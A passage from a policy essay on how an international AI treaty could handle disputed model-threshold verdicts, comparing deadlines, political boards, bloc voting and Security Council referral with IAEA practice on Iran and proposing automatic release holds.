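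Deadlines have to be short and specific, because terms such as "reasonable time" and "forthwith" leave too much room for postponement. They also need a default outcome if someone misses them. The chemical convention's 12-hour limit works because the inspection goes ahead if the council does nothing. For a disputed AI verdict, states might allow 14 days for an objection, 21 for the panel and 7 for the board, six weeks in all. If the board missed its deadline, the panel's version of the verdict would take effect.

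### The case for a political board and against it

A testing body can report that a model is above a threshold, but it has no authority to restrain a government. A board can impose an obligation, and the tested state is more likely to accept it if that state and its allies have a say on the board. A board also lets states without large AI companies influence the outcome. Under the IAEA's Statute, for example, the agency's members elect 22 of the board's 35 governors, with seats for every region except North America.

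Leaving penalties to the board also protects the testers, because a testing body that chose them would soon look like a political actor. Grossi could report what his inspectors had found without deciding how to punish Iran. The Board could also offer Iran more time in return for cooperation, which inspectors had no authority to do.

Bloc voting is the most obvious drawback. China and Russia voted against all three resolutions on Iran described here, while the United States, Britain, France and Germany sponsored them. This does not prove that any of them ignored the evidence, but a state that loses such a vote can easily present it as political. After the September 2026 referral, Iran's mission complained that the Board had acted without consensus, according to The Express Tribune (2026). Requiring consensus would be worse, since one ally of the tested state could then block any decision.

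The referral process also leads to the Security Council, where the United States, China, Russia, Britain and France each have a veto. A referral over an American or Chinese model would probably end in a debate without binding measures, so an AI treaty cannot rely on referral for the two countries that matter most.

The number of cases would be another difficulty. VCDNP (2022), a research centre in Vienna, counted six cases of safeguards non-compliance in the IAEA's history up to then. AI developers release new models every few months, so a board that treated each disputed verdict as a diplomatic crisis would fall behind within a year, and the disputed models would stay in use in the meantime.

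States can reduce the harm from delay by making the verdict's first consequence automatic. A verdict of "above" would put the release on hold without a vote, and the board would vote only to lift or extend the hold. The hold would need an end date, because otherwise a rival bloc could keep a harmless model off the market by preventing a majority.
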